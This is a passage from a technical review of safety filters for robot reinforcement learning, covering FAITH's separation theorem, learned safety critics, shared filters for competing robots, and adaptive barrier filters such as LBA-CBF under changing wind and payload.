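SAFTER's policy was the safest of the four when run without its filter, so training with a filter does not necessarily leave a policy unable to avoid failures on its own. The filter still prevented most of the remaining failures. The policy trained with the simpler filter depended on its filter far more in absolute terms.

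These figures count against the strongest version of the objection, but they don't settle it. The policy learned its safe behaviour with this filter on and then stopped learning. Nobody fine-tuned it for a new reward, which is when it might have lost that behaviour. Cinun and Hu also report no results with the filter off on the new maps, which would have been a harder test of the policy's own behaviour. To test for masking, researchers would measure a policy's failures without the filter, fine-tune it for a new reward behind the filter, and then measure its failures again with the filter on and off.

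### Policy and filter as a pair

The best reply to the objection is that the policy and filter are used together. Cinun and Hu keep the filter on after training, so only filtered commands reach the robot. SafeAdapt's certificate can't be used here because it needs a finite list of states, which a robot that reads 120 laser distances doesn't have, so the realistic choice is between a filter and an uncertified policy.

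The reply is sound as long as the filter runs and its model is right. If the filter stops, the hidden differences between policies reappear. Starting 2 m from a wall without the filter, a policy that proposes 1.5 m/s hits it after 1.3 seconds, and one that proposes 3 m/s hits it after 0.7 seconds. A 0.1-second interruption is harmless at that distance. At 20 cm, the slower policy would still be 5 cm from the wall when the filter came back, but the faster one would already have hit it.

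Developers can monitor how much a policy relies on the filter, while leaving the filter on, by recording both the actions the policy proposes and the actions the robot executes. If the difference between them grows during fine-tuning, the policy is relying more on the filter, even if there are still no collisions.

They can also choose what happens when the filter's program crashes. If the raw proposals went straight to the motors, nothing would correct for what the policy has forgotten. Commanding a stop is safer, and SAFTER's backup trajectory is meant to ensure that the robot can still stop from wherever the last permitted command left it. This protects against a crash, but not against a stale filter, which keeps running and so never triggers the stop.

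## FAITH and the proof that safety and task learning can be separated

A safety filter can stop a robot from doing its job. Oh and colleagues describe a common complaint about a task policy that ignores its filter. The policy keeps proposing unsafe actions, the filter keeps overriding them, and the robot oscillates instead of making progress.

Small corrections can also add up to a poor result. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal directly behind a pillar, and its policy always outputs a movement straight toward the goal. Action projection removes only the part of the movement that would bring the robot too close to the pillar. In front of the pillar, that is the whole movement, so the robot stops there, although a short detour would have reached the goal. Engineers call this a deadlock. Zhang and colleagues call such filters myopic because they minimise the change to the current action without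 accounting for the reward that the robot loses later.

A correction can also take the robot somewhere its policy can't handle. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) applied filters to policies learned from demonstrations. A barrier-function filter often pushed the robot into states unlike those in the training data, and the policy struggled to recover. In simulation, a filter that kept the robot on its intended path and only slowed it down had a 51% higher success rate.

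In all three cases, the task policy hasn't learned to work with the filter. Oh and colleagues prove that if it trains in the filtered environment instead, a perfect filter doesn't reduce its long-run reward.

### Perfect filters

Let Ω* be the largest safe set. An action is safe in a state if every next state it could lead to is also in Ω*. A perfect filter φ turns each proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a) and meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

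1. The executed action is always safe.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The definition doesn't say which safe action should replace an unsafe one. Full braking and the nearest safe action both qualify.

In the filtered environment, proposing a in state s earns the reward r(s, φ(s, a)), and the next state is the one that φ(s, a) leads to. The task policy doesn't need a model of the filter or a penalty for being overridden. The theorem makes three claims about training there:

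- **Safe learning.** The system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever policies the algorithm tries.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
- **Optimality.** If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best safe policy's return.

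The first claim holds because every executed action leads to another state in Ω*, as in Hsu and colleagues' theorem. The second holds because fixed dynamics combined with a fixed filter are still fixed dynamics, so the algorithm's usual convergence proof applies.

For the third claim, Oh and colleagues compare two Bellman equations. The best value in the filtered environment satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

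and the best value for a safe policy satisfies

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

The first condition means the filter never executes an unsafe action, and the second means it executes any safe action the policy proposes. Both maxima are therefore taken over the same executed actions. Each equation has only one solution because γ is below 1, so the two solutions are equal.

Suppose a car near a wall can brake, coast or hold its speed. Braking is worth 1, coasting is worth 3, and holding speed is unsafe. A perfect filter might replace holding speed with braking, which makes the three proposals worth 1, 3 and 1. The best is still 3, the same as for a policy that knew which actions were safe. If the filter also replaced coasting with braking, every proposal would be worth 1, and further training couldn't improve the result.

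### What the theorem assumes

Apart from technical conditions, the proof needs four assumptions:

1. Every training episode starts in Ω*, which must not be empty.
2. The dynamics and the reward function don't change over time.
3. Rewards are bounded.
4. A perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time.

The first assumption is strict because safety has to be certain, not just very likely. If arbitrarily strong gusts of wind were possible, even with tiny probability, a drone might have no safe states. Designers therefore have to assume a limit on how strong disturbances can be.

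A frozen filter meets the requirement that the filter stay the same, but one that keeps learning, like Recovery RL's, does not.

The theorem covers only the end result of training, not its speed. Action aliasing can slow learning, and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) argues that last-moment switches to a fallback controller make policy gradients noisier and bias value estimates. The convergence claim also depends on any conditions in the algorithm's own proof, such as trying every action often enough. Large neural networks rarely meet such conditions in practice.

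The guarantee covers only the policy and filter together. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) report in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that a SAC policy trained behind a barrier filter collided in 98% of episodes once they removed the filter. SAFTER's policy failed in only 4.9% of runs without its filter, so policies vary widely in how much they depend on their filters.

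Gadipudi and colleagues want to remove the filter because it has to process the states and proposals of a whole team of robots at once. With 20 robots, each calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available. So they train the policy to imitate the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states. When each robot observed only its surroundings, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without a filter. But this puts the safe behaviour back into the task policy's weights, where later fine-tuning could erode it.

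### One filter for many tasks

The definition of a safe action doesn't involve the reward, so one filter can work with any number of task policies as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. If either changes, a frozen filter may no longer meet one of its two conditions.

The braking car's filter is designed for brakes that manage 5 m/s², so at 10 m/s it allows 10 m for stopping. If wear reduces the brakes to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m, but the filter still starts braking only 10 m from the wall, and the car hits it at about 4.5 m/s. The filter no longer meets the first condition, so the safety claim fails.

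If a mechanic instead fits brakes that slow the car at 10 m/s², the car needs only 5 m to stop. The old filter still brakes at 10 m, so it blocks actions that are now safe and no longer meets the second condition. The car stays safe but loses performance. An outdated filter can therefore be either too permissive or too cautious.

### Value-based and rollout-based filters

Oh and colleagues tested the theory in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a small two-wheeled car drives to a target among four pillars inside a square wall. In the Circle task, the car earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside the wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall is a violation and ends the episode.

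The car's observations have 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute Ω* exactly. The two filters are therefore built from a recovery policy and a network that estimates the safety value, both trained with reinforcement learning.

The value-based filter uses the network to score an action's safety and switches to the recovery policy if the score is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the recovery policy. It passes the action only if the simulated car nearly stops without a violation. A stopped car stays safe because the obstacles don't move.

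The value-based filter can let a dangerous action through if its learned value is wrong. With the rollout-based filter, a poor recovery policy makes the simulated car crash or fail to stop, so the filter rejects the action. Errors in the learned policy therefore reduce performance but not safety, as long as the simulation is accurate.

The results fit this explanation. In five runs of each task with different random seeds, the rollout-based filter had no violations during training. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO. Oh and colleagues attribute its violations to errors in the network. They tried several thresholds for this filter and kept the one with the best combination of return and safety.

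Neither filter reduced the final return. In Goal, both did about as well as plain SAC. In Circle, the policy behind the rollout-based filter learned fastest and reached a higher return than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward for speed often leads an unfiltered policy into the wall.

Training the safety policy took two million steps, while the task policies trained for only 100,000 to 150,000. The violation counts cover only the task training. This much training for a filter is easier to justify if several policies can share it, but these experiments didn't test that. The two tasks have different obstacles and observations, so each needed its own filter.

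### Conditions for simulating ahead

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated robot arms. The task policies take camera images and a written instruction, and propose half a second of movement at a time. The filter copies the simulator's exact state and tests the proposal in the copy. If it predicts a violation, such as knocking an object or pressing too hard, it tests 15 alternatives from the same policy. If all are unsafe, it also tries two simple fallback movements.

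On the LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus benchmark tasks, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. In one combination of policy and tasks, safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. The policies had not trained with the filter, so this is the kind of drop in performance that critics of filtering have in mind. Even so, the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 points.

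Bolla also trained critics to predict the violations without simulating. The best critic ranked a random unsafe case above a random safe one about 86% of the time when the cases came from different situations. Among 16 candidate actions in the same situation, the figure was only 55% to 56%, where guessing would give 50%. A critic that saw the state but not the action did just as well on the first test, so the high score mostly reflected how dangerous the situation was. A filter has to distinguish safe from unsafe actions in the same situation, which the critics had little opportunity to learn because only 1,641 of their 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe candidates.

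Simulating ahead requires accurate physical estimates and fast computation. When Bolla added errors to the object positions, with a median of 3.18 mm, the filter lost 70% of its benefit on one set of tasks and 34% on another. In a separate test without the robot running, a 10% error in friction also made the filter choose worse actions. When the filter had to search for an alternative, it took 5 to 8 seconds, but the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

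### FAITH's safety critic

*FAITH* (October 2026) tries to make a learned filter that is fast enough for a humanoid robot and doesn't need a simulator at run time. Zhang and colleagues define a harm function h(s), which is positive in the failure set and negative outside it. Their safety critic estimates the worst harm that will follow an action, assuming that the robot does its best to avoid harm from then on:

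Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

SQRL's critic instead averages over the actions its policy would take, so its scores depend on that policy.

Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s, 12 m from the wall, and h is minus the distance to the wall. If it holds its speed for a tenth of a second, it will be 11 m away and can still stop 1 m short. FAITH's ideal critic scores this action at −1, which is safe, whatever the task policy. A critic like SQRL's, without a discount, would predict a certain crash if the task policy never brakes. Fine-tuning the task policy doesn't change what FAITH's critic is supposed to predict, although it may bring the robot into states where the critic has had too little training.

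Finding the least harmful next action is hard when a robot has dozens of joints. FAITH trains a second network, the backup actor μ, to propose one. The critic then learns from the target

y = (1 − γ_h) h(s) + γ_h max{ h(s), Q(s′, μ(s′)) },

where γ_h is a discount just for safety. This discount can hide danger. Suppose the car is 10.5 m from the wall and holds its speed. It will then be 9.5 m away and unable to stop in time, so the next state's correct score is +0.5. With γ_h = 0.9, the target is 0.1 × (−10.5) + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.6, which labels an unsafe action as safe. A discount closer to 1 reduces the error, and the filter can also require a safety margin. Zhang and colleagues treat the critic as a practical estimate, with no formal guarantee.

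### A network that corrects actions

Projecting an action with a learned critic would normally require a search at every step. FAITH trains a network to output the correction directly. The executed action is

a_exec = a_task + Δ(s, a_task),

cut off at the robot's limits. The network minimises

‖a_exec − a_task‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, a_exec) + δ),

where δ is the safety margin. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions that the critic considers unsafe. The network starts out making almost no corrections, and λ grows during training until safety outweighs the size of the correction.

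The same formula covers states in which no action is safe, where an ordinary projection has no solution. Every action is then penalised, so a large λ pushes the network towards the least harmful one. An exact minimiser would have a predicted harm within D²/λ of the lowest possible, where D is the greatest distance between two actions. For a single motor command between −1 and 1, D² is 4, so λ = 400 guarantees a predicted harm within 0.01 of the lowest possible. A trained network only approximates the exact minimiser.

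Zhang and colleagues compared the network with a search through 1,025 random actions. The search was 18 times slower. It was about as safe as the network in a simple system but less safe in Safety Gymnasium's Circle task, where the search was safe in 96.9% of runs and the network in 100%.

The task policy trains with PPO in the filtered environment, using only the task reward, while the filter's networks keep learning from a large store of past experience. As the task policy improves, it produces fewer violations, so a critic trained only on recent data could become worse at recognizing unsafe states. FAITH therefore keeps old unsafe and near-boundary examples. It also lets the backup actor control some runs, so that the critic trains on the results of that actor's actions. Without those runs, safety fell from 100% to 83.9% in the simple system and to 97.7% in the Circle task.

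### Results on a humanoid

The main tests used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Protected regions near the robot represented people, and a run was unsafe if any part of the robot entered one. Falling over did not count as a violation by itself. In the Walking-Avoid task, the robot had to follow speed commands while staying out of these regions. The table gives results from 4,096 runs per method. A higher α makes the barrier filter more permissive.

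| Method | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier filter, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and had about 2 unsafe runs. The barrier filter had almost the same return but about 12 unsafe runs. It was at a disadvantage because the policy it corrected had never trained with it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of FAITH's advantage came from the learned critic.

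In a second task, the simulation pushed the robot at the start of each run. The robot stayed safe in 85.5% of runs with FAITH, 84.5% with the best barrier filter and 21.5% with the unfiltered policy. FAITH's return was about a third lower than the others', because the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region when necessary. Zhang and colleagues also showed this behaviour on a real G1, but didn't measure how often it worked.

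### Freezing the filter and training a new policy

In the humanoid experiments, the filter and the policy learned together. Zhang and colleagues also froze a finished FAITH filter and trained a new PPO policy through it. This resembles the case where a designer wants to keep a safety component while the task policy adapts.

The test used two small environments. In the first, a point moves along a line and can accelerate by at most 1 unit. It must stay between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2, so pursuing the reward always pushes it towards the failure set. The table compares policies trained through different filters with the best possible safe controller. The safety figures cover only starting states from which the point could still avoid a violation.

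| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO with an exact barrier filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH, filter and policy learning together | −220.64 | 100% |
| New PPO policy with the frozen FAITH filter | −221.09 | 99.98% |
| PPO with a simplified barrier filter, α = 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO with a simplified barrier filter, α = 3 | −187.46 | 0% |

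A policy trained through the exact barrier filter came within 0.03 of the best safe return, which closely matches the theorem's prediction. The frozen FAITH filter reduced the return slightly more and allowed a violation in about one run in 5,000.

The simplified barrier filters are imperfect because they assume that the point can change its speed instantly. With α = 3, the filter permits a speed of 1.5 at position 0.5, where the point needs a distance of 1.125 to stop but has only 0.5. Every run broke the constraint, and the policy earned more reward than any safe controller could. With α = 0.5, the speed limit was low enough to keep almost every run safe, but it lowered the return by about 22 points, even though the policy had trained with the filter.

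In the second environment, the Circle task, the new policy was safe in every run. Its return was 18.5, compared with 19.2 for the original pair, which is within the variation between seeds. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the task policy without accounting for the filter's effects, the return dropped to 9.0. This supports the theorem-based reply to the performance objection, which is that training the policy with the filter on removes much of the performance loss from filtering.

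The frozen filter therefore worked well, but under favourable conditions. The dynamics and reward were unchanged. The filter had already learned from a policy trained on that reward, so its training had probably included most of the states the new policy would visit. Fine-tuning for a different reward could lead the policy to states that were less common in that training. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the test on the humanoid, where a critic has far more states to cover.

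### Sharing a filter between competing robots

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a filter without any task reward and then reused it with several policies. Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), prepares four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

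FAITH first trains the filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then trains the task policies with the filter on. The aim is a policy with low exploitability, meaning that an opponent who targets its weaknesses does little better than they would against perfect play.

Wu and colleagues extend the separation theorem to such games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can do better by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can do better by switching to another safe policy in the original game. Otherwise, that player could propose the same actions in the filtered game, where the filter would pass them, and gain the same advantage. The result covers only opponents who also play safely.

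To test whether the filter could be reused, they added it to four kinds of policy that had trained without it. The table shows the change when they switched the filter on. In the symmetric game both robots try to score, while in the asymmetric game one attacks and the other defends. All figures are percentages.

| Policy | Symmetric wins | Symmetric safe games | Asymmetric wins | Asymmetric safe games |
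|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |
| S2C, trained with the filter | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |

The filter made the robots safer in seven of the eight cases, so its safety benefit carried over to policies it had never worked with. Its effect on performance was less consistent. In the asymmetric game, three of the four policies won less often with the filter, one of them by 22 points with no gain in safety. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the policies repeatedly proposing actions that the filter overrides. The S2C policy had learned to avoid unnecessary overrides and won the most games.

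A designer can therefore add a filter to a finished policy to improve safety, but may have to train the policy further with the filter on to restore its performance. Even then, about a tenth of S2C's games included a violation. In ten real games as attacker against a human, the robot scored seven times and stayed safe eight times.

*CrossSafe* (2026) attempts wider reuse, with one filter for several tasks and robot arms. The filter reduced the share of runs that ended in a collision from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots it had trained on and to 49.8% on a robot it hadn't. Collisions fell in 21 of 25 combinations of task and robot when the robot was familiar, and in 19 of 25 when it wasn't.

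### Whether policies learn to use a filter's mistakes

A learned filter will pass some unsafe actions by mistake, and training for reward could make a policy choose those actions more often. Suppose a task has ten unsafe shortcuts that all save time, and the filter blocks nine. The policy gains nothing by proposing those nine, but the tenth earns extra reward, so training makes it more likely. The policy may end up taking it in every run, even though the filter blocks 90% of the shortcuts.

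No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, so it remains an inference. Some support comes from methods that have no filter and train the policy against a learned estimate of cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that one such method severely underestimated the cost of its policy's actions and satisfied its constraint poorly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of constraint violations. In these methods, training pushes the policy directly towards actions with a low estimated cost. A policy behind a filter learns only from the outcomes of its actions, so the effect may be weaker.

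A policy can also reach a filter's weak spots without being rewarded for doing so. In the cart experiments of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, the goal-seeking policy moved towards states that the safety policy had rarely visited during training, because the two had different objectives.

Other results give less cause for concern. In the symmetric game, S2C's policy was about as safe as the filtered policies that had never trained with the filter, and in the asymmetric game it was safer than all of them. If training had taught it to exploit the filter's mistakes, it would probably have been less safe. However, a violation loses the game, so the task reward also discourages violations. Violations also ended the episode in Oh and colleagues' tests. FAITH's frozen filter kept the system safe even though the reward favoured leaving the safe region, but that system has only two state variables,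 so there were few regions where the critic could be wrong.

The risk is probably greatest when a violation does not reduce the policy's reward, as when a robot arm can tip over a mug and still finish its task. Researchers could test for this risk directly by freezing a learned filter, fine-tuning a policy on a reward that ignores violations, and measuring whether a growing share of the actions the filter allows lead to violations.

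Rejecting unfamiliar actions, as Shithil and Liu's system does, is a partial defence. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) likewise intervenes when its uncertainty about the outcome exceeds a threshold. This can close gaps caused by missing data, but the filter will still allow an action that it confidently misjudges as safe.

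## Barrier filters when wind, payload or friction changes

A change in the wind is enough to make a barrier filter stale. In still air, the robot that starts 2 m from a wall never arrives, because its filter limits its approach to 0.5 times its distance p per second. Now suppose a wind pushes it towards the wall at 0.4 m/s, and the filter's model leaves this out. If the task policy uses its full allowance, the distance changes at the rate

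dp/dt = −0.5p − 0.4,

which gives p(t) = 2.8e^(−t/2) − 0.8. The robot hits the wall after about 2.5 seconds. By then the filter has cut the commanded speed to zero, and the wind alone carries the robot into the wall.

With the wind included in the model, the rule becomes u ≤ 0.5p − 0.4, where u is the commanded speed towards the wall and p is the distance from it. The limit 2 m from the wall falls from 1 to 0.6 m/s. Closer than 0.8 m, the robot has to drive away from the wall to offset part of the wind.

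### Planning for the worst wind

A robust filter assumes the worst wind its designers consider possible. If that is 0.9 m/s, the limit at 2 m is 0.1 m/s, and the robot is safe in any wind up to 0.9 m/s. But in still air the robot can never get closer than 1.8 m to the wall, so it can't do a job there.

### Narrowing the estimate

An adaptive filter estimates the wind from the robot's movements. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) introduced an early version. In *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020), Lopez, Slotine and How point out that the early version's basic condition never lets the safety margin shrink, so the wall robot couldn't approach the wall at all.

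Their own method keeps a range of possible values and guards against all of them. Each new measurement rules some values out. Suppose the robot starts with a range of 0 to 0.9 m/s and can measure the wind to within 0.1 m/s. A reading of 0.4 narrows the range to 0.3–0.5, and a reading of 0.35 then narrows it to 0.3–0.45. The speed limit at 2 m rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.55 m/s, close to the ideal 0.6. (The full method also adjusts a single best estimate and adds a margin that shrinks with the range.)

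Lopez and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft with two unknown aerodynamic parameters and a limit on its pitch rate. During a half loop, the parameter ranges shrank by 63.0% and 90.5%, and the aircraft reached 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate. In a gentler manoeuvre, the ranges shrank by only 16.5% and 77.3%, because the flight provided less information about the parameters. The method in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) also starts with cautious bounds and shrinks them using new data.

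Researchers disagree about whether the estimator can be a separate module. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) warns that separate modules risk violations while the estimate is still settling, and couples the estimate to the safety margin instead. Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate*, prove that a separate estimator can work if it always supplies a set containing the true values. Both positions can be right, because the risk during settling comes from relying on a single estimate, and a filter that guards against the whole set avoids it.

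Filters that predict a stop, as SAFTER does, have the same weakness, because an outdated model predicts the wrong stopping path. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) tighten the safety conditions depending on how far errors in the estimated parameters could shift the predicted path.

### A second change

The proofs by Lopez and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues both assume that the true parameters are constant. If the wind changes again, a range that only shrinks can't widen to include the new values.

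Suppose the wind rises to 0.8 m/s after the range has narrowed to 0.3–0.45. The next reading gives a range of 0.7–0.9. Lopez and colleagues combine ranges by taking the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds. Here that gives an impossible range, with a lower bound of 0.7 and an upper bound of 0.45. If the filter kept using 0.45 as the worst case, the robot would hit the wall in about 2.7 seconds. A program could at least detect the crossed bounds and return to the starting range.

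A smaller change is harder to detect. If the wind rises to 0.5 m/s instead, the next reading allows 0.4–0.6, and the overlap is 0.4–0.45. This narrower estimate excludes the true wind, and further readings close to 0.5 won't contradict it. The robot hits the wall after about six seconds.

### LBA-CBF: choosing among many models

AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, avoid the shrinking range by comparing many models on recent data only. The name stands for "look-back adaptive control barrier functions". The method works as follows:

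1. The designers prepare a bank of candidate models, each with its own values for quantities such as wind, payload or friction.
2. At every step, a program feeds the robot's previous state and action into all the candidates and compares their predictions with the state the robot actually reached.
3. It adds up each candidate's squared errors over the last W steps, the look-back window.
4. It keeps every candidate whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest total.
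5. The filter chooses the action nearest to the proposed one that meets the barrier condition under all the candidates it has kept.

Suppose the wall robot has candidates for winds of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m/s, takes a step every 0.1 seconds and uses W = 5. The true wind is 0.4 m/s, so the 0.4 candidate predicts every position exactly. The 0.2 and 0.6 candidates are each wrong by 2 cm per step, which gives a total squared error of 20 cm² over the window. The 0 and 0.8 candidates are each wrong by 4 cm per step, which gives 80 cm².

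With η = 0, the filter keeps only the 0.4 m/s wind candidate, and the speed limit at 2 m is the ideal 0.6 m/s. With η = 20, it also guards against 0.6 m/s of wind, so the limit falls to 0.4 m/s. With η = 80, it keeps every candidate in the bank and becomes a robust filter with a limit of 0.2 m/s. The designer can therefore use η to set the filter anywhere between fully adaptive and fully robust.

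Many adaptive methods require the unknown quantity to enter the dynamics linearly. A bank of models does not, which helps with payload and tyre friction. The choice of model doesn't depend on the reward, so fine-tuning the task policy can change which data the filter receives but can't train the filter to be more permissive.

### The delay before the filter recognises a change

Suppose the wind jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 m/s. For a few steps, the window contains both old and new data. The table shows the total errors of the three relevant candidates, in cm².

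| Steps since the change | 0.4 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.8 m/s | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 64 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 32 | 20 | 48 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 48 | 20 | 32 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 64 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.8 |

With η = 0, the filter takes four steps, or 0.4 seconds, to select the right model. A robot that was 2 m from the wall ends up about 11 cm closer to it than if the filter had selected that model immediately. This is harmless at 2 m, but a robot 10 cm from the wall would hit it.

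With η = 20, the filter guards against 0.6 m/s from the start and against 0.8 m/s after three steps, which reduces the 11 cm to about 5 cm. A shorter window would also react faster, but measurement noise would affect the ranking more, and with W = 1 a single noisy measurement determines the choice.

### The guarantee and its conditions

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safe stays safe if four conditions hold at every step:

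- **The bank contains a cautious enough model.** At least one candidate must be no more optimistic about safety than the true dynamics. If the true wind is 0.5 m/s, the 0.6 candidate qualifies.
- **The filter keeps that model.** This requires a large enough η. The filter can't calculate how large, because it doesn't know which candidate is the cautious one. Only keeping the whole bank makes sure of it.
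- **Some available action satisfies every model the filter has kept.** A larger η makes this harder.
- **The change itself doesn't make the current state unsafe.** If a car is doing 10 m/s at 12 m from a wall when ice halves its braking from 5 to 2.5 m/s², it suddenly needs 20 m to stop, and no filter can save it.

The last condition matters when actions affect safety with a delay, as braking does. The wall robot sets its speed directly, so it meets this condition automatically.

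Most of the experiments used η = 0, which means the filter uses the best-fitting model even if that model is slightly optimistic. They are evidence that the method works in practice, but the filter was not guaranteed to meet the second condition.

If no candidate fits, the filter still picks the best one, because it only compares candidates with each other. Suppose the wind is 1.2 m/s and the bank stops at 0.8. The filter selects 0.8, which leaves 0.4 m/s unaccounted for, and the robot hits the wall after 2.5 seconds, just as it did with no correction for a 0.4 m/s wind. A larger η doesn't help, since every candidate wind speed is too low. The best candidate's error would be unusually large, though, so a designer could add an alarm that stops the robot when the lowest total error exceeds a limit. AL-Sunni and colleagues leave the design of an adequate bank to future work.

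### Tests with wind, payload and tyres

In the main test, a simulated drone had to fly through five gates, each 0.84 m wide. The wind reversed three times without warning, and an unknown payload made the drone 30% heavier. A fixed controller proposed commands that would fly the drone straight at the goal, so the filter had to do all the obstacle avoidance. The bank had 11,341 models, and the window covered 0.1 seconds. The table gives results from 26 random starts.

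| Filter | Safe | Reached goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter given the true parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive filter | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive filter | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance-observer filter | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Robust filter | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model with no wind or payload | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The robust filter was safe only because the drone climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and never came back. The robust adaptive filter did best among the alternatives, but by a measure based on squared corrections, it changed the proposed commands about nine times as much as LBA-CBF did.

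The comparison favours LBA-CBF in one respect. The three adaptive alternatives estimated the disturbance as an extra force, while LBA-CBF's bank also had a parameter for the payload, which changes how strongly the rotors accelerate the drone. In a separate test of bank size, adding the payload parameter clearly reduced the prediction error.

When the program couldn't find an action that met all the conditions, it fell back on sending the proposed command to the drone unfiltered. With the three adaptive alternatives, every collision followed such a failure near an obstacle. A safer fallback might have prevented some of these collisions, so the table reflects the choice of fallback as well as the quality of the estimates.

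Raising η made the drone stay further from obstacles. On the original course and several randomly altered ones, its median closest approach was 16.7 cm with η = 0, 21.0 cm with η = 0.01 and 26.7 cm with η = 0.05.

AL-Sunni and colleagues then tested a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, with a bank of 250,000 models and η = 0. In one test, a fan blew the drone towards an obstacle as it flew past to a goal. The drone came too close to the obstacle in six of eight flights with a fixed model, but in none of eight with LBA-CBF. In another test, the drone hovered with a weight swinging from a rope, and the researchers cut the rope in flight. With LBA-CBF, the drone stayed safe through the swinging and the release, while with the fixed model it violated the constraint before the rope was cut.

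They also used the method in the controller that planned a small race car's path. With it, the car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, whereas with a fixed model it crashed on both. The crash on rubber tyres is hard to attribute to a change of tyre, because the researchers had fitted the fixed model to data from rubber tyres.

An external motion-capture system measured the Crazyflie's position. A robot that has to estimate its own position could mistake a sensor error for wind. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) addresses position errors separately, with a safety margin that a tracked ground robot adjusts as it drives.

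### Neural Barriers: learning the error of the model

A bank covers only the kinds of change its designers thought of. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network during flight to predict the error of a simple model. The filter adds the network's correction to the simple model and allows for a further error of up to D. If the network predicts a wind of 0.4 m/s and D is 0.1 m/s, the wall robot's filter guards against a wind of 0.5 m/s.

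The network is a neural ODE, so it outputs rates of change, which a solver turns into predicted states. This lets it learn directly from recorded states, even if the time between recordings varies. The controller runs 100 times a second, but the program updates D only 10 times a second and the network about twice a second. This causes a slow start, which Pan and colleagues call a "learning delay".

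The program sets D by conformal prediction, a way of turning past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose it has nine errors from data the network hasn't trained on. If conditions stay the same, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so there is an 80% chance it will be no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine. The program uses that error as D. This works for any network, however inaccurate, because a worse network produces a larger D.

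The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A change in the wind breaks this assumption. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, reduce the damage by giving older errors less weight. An error from k steps ago might get the weight ρᵏ, with ρ below 1. They prove that

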